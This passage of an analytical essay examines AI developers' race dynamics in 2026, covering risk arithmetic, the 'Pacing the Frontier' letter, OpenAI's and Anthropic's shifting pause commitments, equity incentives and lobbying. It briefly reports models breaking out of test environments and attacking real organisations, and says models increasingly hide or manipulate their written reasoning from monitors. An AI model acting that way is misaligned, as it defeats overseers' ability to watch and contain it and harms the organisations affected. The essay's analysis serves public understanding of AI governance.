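The model also assumes that only the first system matters. If both companies build one and the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, compared with 15 percent if the rival builds alone. The careful company would then add to the danger unless its system could protect people from the rival's. Pachocki considers such protection the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but says it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

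Even if the argument is right, the remaining risk is 13.5 percent. The company has shown that leaving would be worse, but not that anyone should accept the race. An agreement that brought the rival's risk down to the company's own 10 percent would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, more than three times as much as staying does. Anyone who believes the argument therefore has a strong reason to seek such an agreement.

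### What is known about each term

Nobody can say with much confidence who will build the decisive system. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of that policy, believes several developers are close together. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) refers to companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" that would treat a pause by someone else as an opportunity. If four competitors were equally strong, each would have a 25 percent chance of building the decisive system.

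It is harder to judge whether the leading companies differ much in risk. Anthropic and OpenAI can't each be safer than the other, although both could be safer than a third company. Outside reviewers graded them almost equally in July 2026. Gottheimer (2026) pointed out in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* that both have had models break out of test environments and attack real organisations. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a company may be much more careful than its rivals but only slightly safer.

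There is some evidence that a company's care reduces lesser dangers. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) better than they would have without the policy. The improvement covers help with chemical and biological weapons for people with little expertise, a danger he doesn't count among the very worst.

A careful company might also make its rivals safer. If its example lowers the rival's risk by *e*, staying removes another (1 − *s*) × *e*. With the starting figures, lowering the rival's risk by one percentage point would raise the gain from 1.5 to 2.2 points. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that the idea of such frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and the EU. This is the best evidence in favour of staying,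 but it doesn't show that the example had to come from a frontier developer. Karnofsky helped the nonprofit METR develop and promote the idea in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. Competition could also lead the rival to cut corners. If that raised its risk by two points, nearly all of the 1.5-point gain would disappear.

The acceleration is the hardest term to estimate, because nobody can observe the race that would have happened without Anthropic. Pachocki attributes most progress to growing computing power. If he is right, one company's departure might slow progress very little, since its chips and researchers would go to its competitors. But a strong new competitor also attracts investment, which pays for more chips, and gives the others a reason to hurry. The time lost to acceleration could matter a great deal. Writing in a personal capacity, Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI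 development for the sake of safety* that humanity will be destroyed if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe.

A company that relies on the race argument therefore makes at least four estimates, each about as uncertain as a p(doom). In the example, the 1.5-point margin is much smaller than the plausible error in any of them. The argument could be correct, but companies have a strong interest in believing it and haven't published figures that would let anyone check it.

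### "Pacing the Frontier"

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem from game theory, to explain why no company stops. In this dilemma, every company would prefer all of them slowing down to all of them racing. But each does better by racing, whether or not the others slow down, so they all race. They can escape if each can make a binding promise to slow down if the others do too.

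On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for help in making such promises possible. The full text is in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that AI could soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

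The statement had 1,224 signatures a day after publication and more than 1,300 a week later. Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed it. An early count that thezvi quotes found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind division (1.9 percent). The percentages are based on LinkedIn data. The share among researchers is probably higher, since the staff totals include people in jobs such as sales. xAI was missing at first, but Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, later described the signatories as coming from every American frontier company.

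OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but neither added a promise about its own training. Signing does not commit anyone to slow down, refuse a task or accept a particular limit. OpenAI believes the world may need to control the pace of AI "at some point in the future", and it hopes to contribute to US-led work on the tools for doing so. Anthropic said its own research on self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools.

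Signing didn't necessarily mean supporting a slowdown either. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

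Soares called the statement soft-pedalling. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it might bring. According to thezvi, the wording had to be vague to attract so many prominent signatures. That seems right, and the compromise probably made the statement more useful in Washington. But a legislator who reads it learns that insiders are worried without learning how large they think the risk is.

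The tools would have to let each country and company check that the others were keeping to an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given territory build AI above a specified level of ability. An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, would have companies pause certain work whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would receive a warning and pause too. One obstacle, which Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed, is that antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. That is a good reason to ask a government for help, since only a government can make such cooperation legal or force unwilling companies to join.

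### What OpenAI has promised

Pachocki's essay appeared on September 6, 2026. In it he promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This goes further than the July statement, because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. But he doesn't explain what would make withholding necessary or who at OpenAI would decide. (OpenAI did halt its frontier training two weeks later.)

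Most of his statements about the industry are judgements or hopes. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share the same safety requirements, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those requirements. He also lists building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals. The essay therefore commits the company to a specific and dangerous line of research, while its commitment to restraint remains general.

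OpenAI moved closer to a specific rule that autumn. On September 21, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people became more capable. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further.

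According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI could plausibly fail a strict version, because it relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and Pachocki admits that this is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages in training, and supervision can teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

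OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower numbers are better. Perplexity is easy to measure and has tracked progress well in the past. But developers now make models much more capable by training them to reason after they have learned to predict text, and this may not lower perplexity at all. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in ability, so the decision would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

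Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. This is too harsh, because a limit that can rise still restrains a developer that fails the check. But OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, so nobody can tell whether any developer would fail. In the proposal, OpenAI asks other companies to agree to shared rules, but it doesn't commit to stopping at a particular point if they refuse.

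On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced two measures that Anthropic would take on its own. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). These delays are small, but anyone can check whether Anthropic keeps to them. Together with OpenAI's halts, they show that a leading company can withstand a few weeks' pause on its own, but not that it could withstand a pause of a year or more.

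### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's earlier policies contained a much stronger promise than a six-week delay. The table compares the successive versions, based on quotations in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, GovAI's analysis, and the text of the July 2026 policy.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | What competitors' behaviour changes |
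|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic must "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | It may loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic won't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
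| February 2026 | No general promise to pause; the strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
| April to July 2026 | As in February, but Anthropic may also consider pausing in other cases | As in February |

GovAI points out that the promise to pause was never unconditional, because the 2023 and 2024 versions both had an escape clause. But the clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

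The 2026 conditions for a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. One commitment to delay applies when Anthropic has a lead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies when it has no lead, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A single careless or secretive competitor at or near this level therefore releases Anthropic from both commitments. People worried about a race most expect several companies to be close together, with at least one of them careless. For that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

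Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. One company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels in its old policy. A RAND study found that the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Political support for regulation had also been weaker than Anthropic hoped. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

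Anthropic had also expected dangerous capabilities to be easier to recognise. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, and even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Karnofsky fears that if Anthropic paused while the evidence was this unclear, others would see the pause as a false alarm and carry on.

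Karnofsky gives another reason, which bears on whether companies can judge their own risks. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, at great cost to its business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. People so senior rarely describe this pressure from the inside, and his account supports the experts who told Schuett and colleagues that companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds.

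Anthropic removed the pressure by removing the consequence, but it could have kept the consequence and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The new policy provides for outside review of some risk reports, though GovAI notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Letting outsiders decide would not have addressed the company's other objection, that pausing alone might make the world less safe.

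Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies would see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it, and that promising to pause wouldn't persuade them to join. If they would rather race even when everyone else is willing to stop, no voluntary agreement would change their minds, and only governments could make them stop. The many signatures on the July statement suggest that he may be too pessimistic about some competitors, but his argument holds even if only a few are unwilling to pause.

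In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. GovAI's reviewers were alarmed at first, because a promise to pause makes it embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and because an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new transparency measures. But they ultimately preferred an honest policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They added that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

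Both sides can be partly right. The old promise was distorting Anthropic's decisions, and replacing it before it applied was more honest than waiting until it became inconvenient. But a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected stopping to hurt too much. Governments and rival companies now have less reason to rely on any such voluntary promise, including the shared checks that OpenAI proposes.

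### Money

Competition isn't the only reason that companies keep building. Their staff also own shares whose value depends on it, and a simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares, and a year's pause would reduce their value by 30 percent. The pause would cost the employee $3 million. If it also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million expected lives. To the employee personally, however, at Jones's value of $10 million for a life, that point is worth only $100,000, a thirtieth of the loss. The employee would have to value their own life at $300 million for the pause to pay off. (Rich people do value their lives more highly, so the real gap may be smaller.)

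Staff members' large holdings are well documented, but whether the money changes their decisions is mostly conjecture. Coxon gave up unvested shares, and some colleagues who stayed have publicly described dangers that could frighten investors. The closest thing to direct evidence is Karnofsky's account that the cost to the company, though not necessarily his own wealth, put pressure on the assessment of risk.

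A stock-market listing could increase the pressure, because the share price would fall on the day a company announced a long pause. Anthropic was preparing to list in September 2026, so this is still a prediction. The law doesn't force executives at Anthropic or OpenAI to put shareholders first, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

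### Who leaves and who goes ahead

If the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, a company's staff gradually become more optimistic on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 percent of the staff are very worried, and each year 20 percent of them leave, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. If new employees have the same mix of views as those who remain, the worried share falls to 32 percent after three years.

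Coxon and several others left over safety, but there's no good evidence that such departures have made any company more optimistic overall. Anthropic had the highest share of signatories in July, and Marks thinks concern there rises with seniority. Selection probably has a stronger effect on whether employees believe that working at a frontier developer is harmful, since people who think it is mostly don't apply, while those who think it helps are more likely to join and stay. So when employees agree that their company should remain in the race, that is weak evidence that it should.

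Selection also happens between companies. Suppose five developers independently consider whether a system is safe enough to build. It isn't, but each has a 20 percent chance of concluding that it is. The probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

In what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone and is also the most likely to have made a mistake. It is unclear how well this describes the actual race, because the companies read one another's research and so don't judge independently. But the idea still gives a company a reason to distrust its own optimism when its competitors are more cautious.

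### Shared responsibility

People are often slower to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

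Applying this to AI companies is conjecture. The students had minutes to react and couldn't discuss the emergency with the other listeners, whereas AI researchers have had years to talk to one another. The companies' documents are better evidence that responsibility has moved. Anthropic's old policy made the company responsible for keeping the risk from its own models acceptable. The new one treats low risk as something the whole industry must achieve, and "Pacing the Frontier" asks a government to start the work. Each step is reasonable if no company can solve the problem alone, but together they leave nobody with a duty to keep the total risk low until the industry or a government accepts the task.

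### Lobbying

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is weaker than the policy it publicly says would keep catastrophic risk low. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The bill would put much of that burden on the government, which could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a large disaster.

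OpenAI's position has varied more. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 Brockman became one of the first large donors to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes many state AI laws and has campaigned against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In 2026 he co-wrote the proposal for limits on superintelligence. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's June 2026 federal blueprint was far more detailed about overriding state laws than about safety thresholds.

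These inconsistencies are documented, but the motives are conjecture. OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, and Brockman made his donation as an individual. Anthropic may have written a weak bill because it thought Congress would reject a strong one. Both companies may instead favour strict rules in principle but resist any that would slow them down soon.
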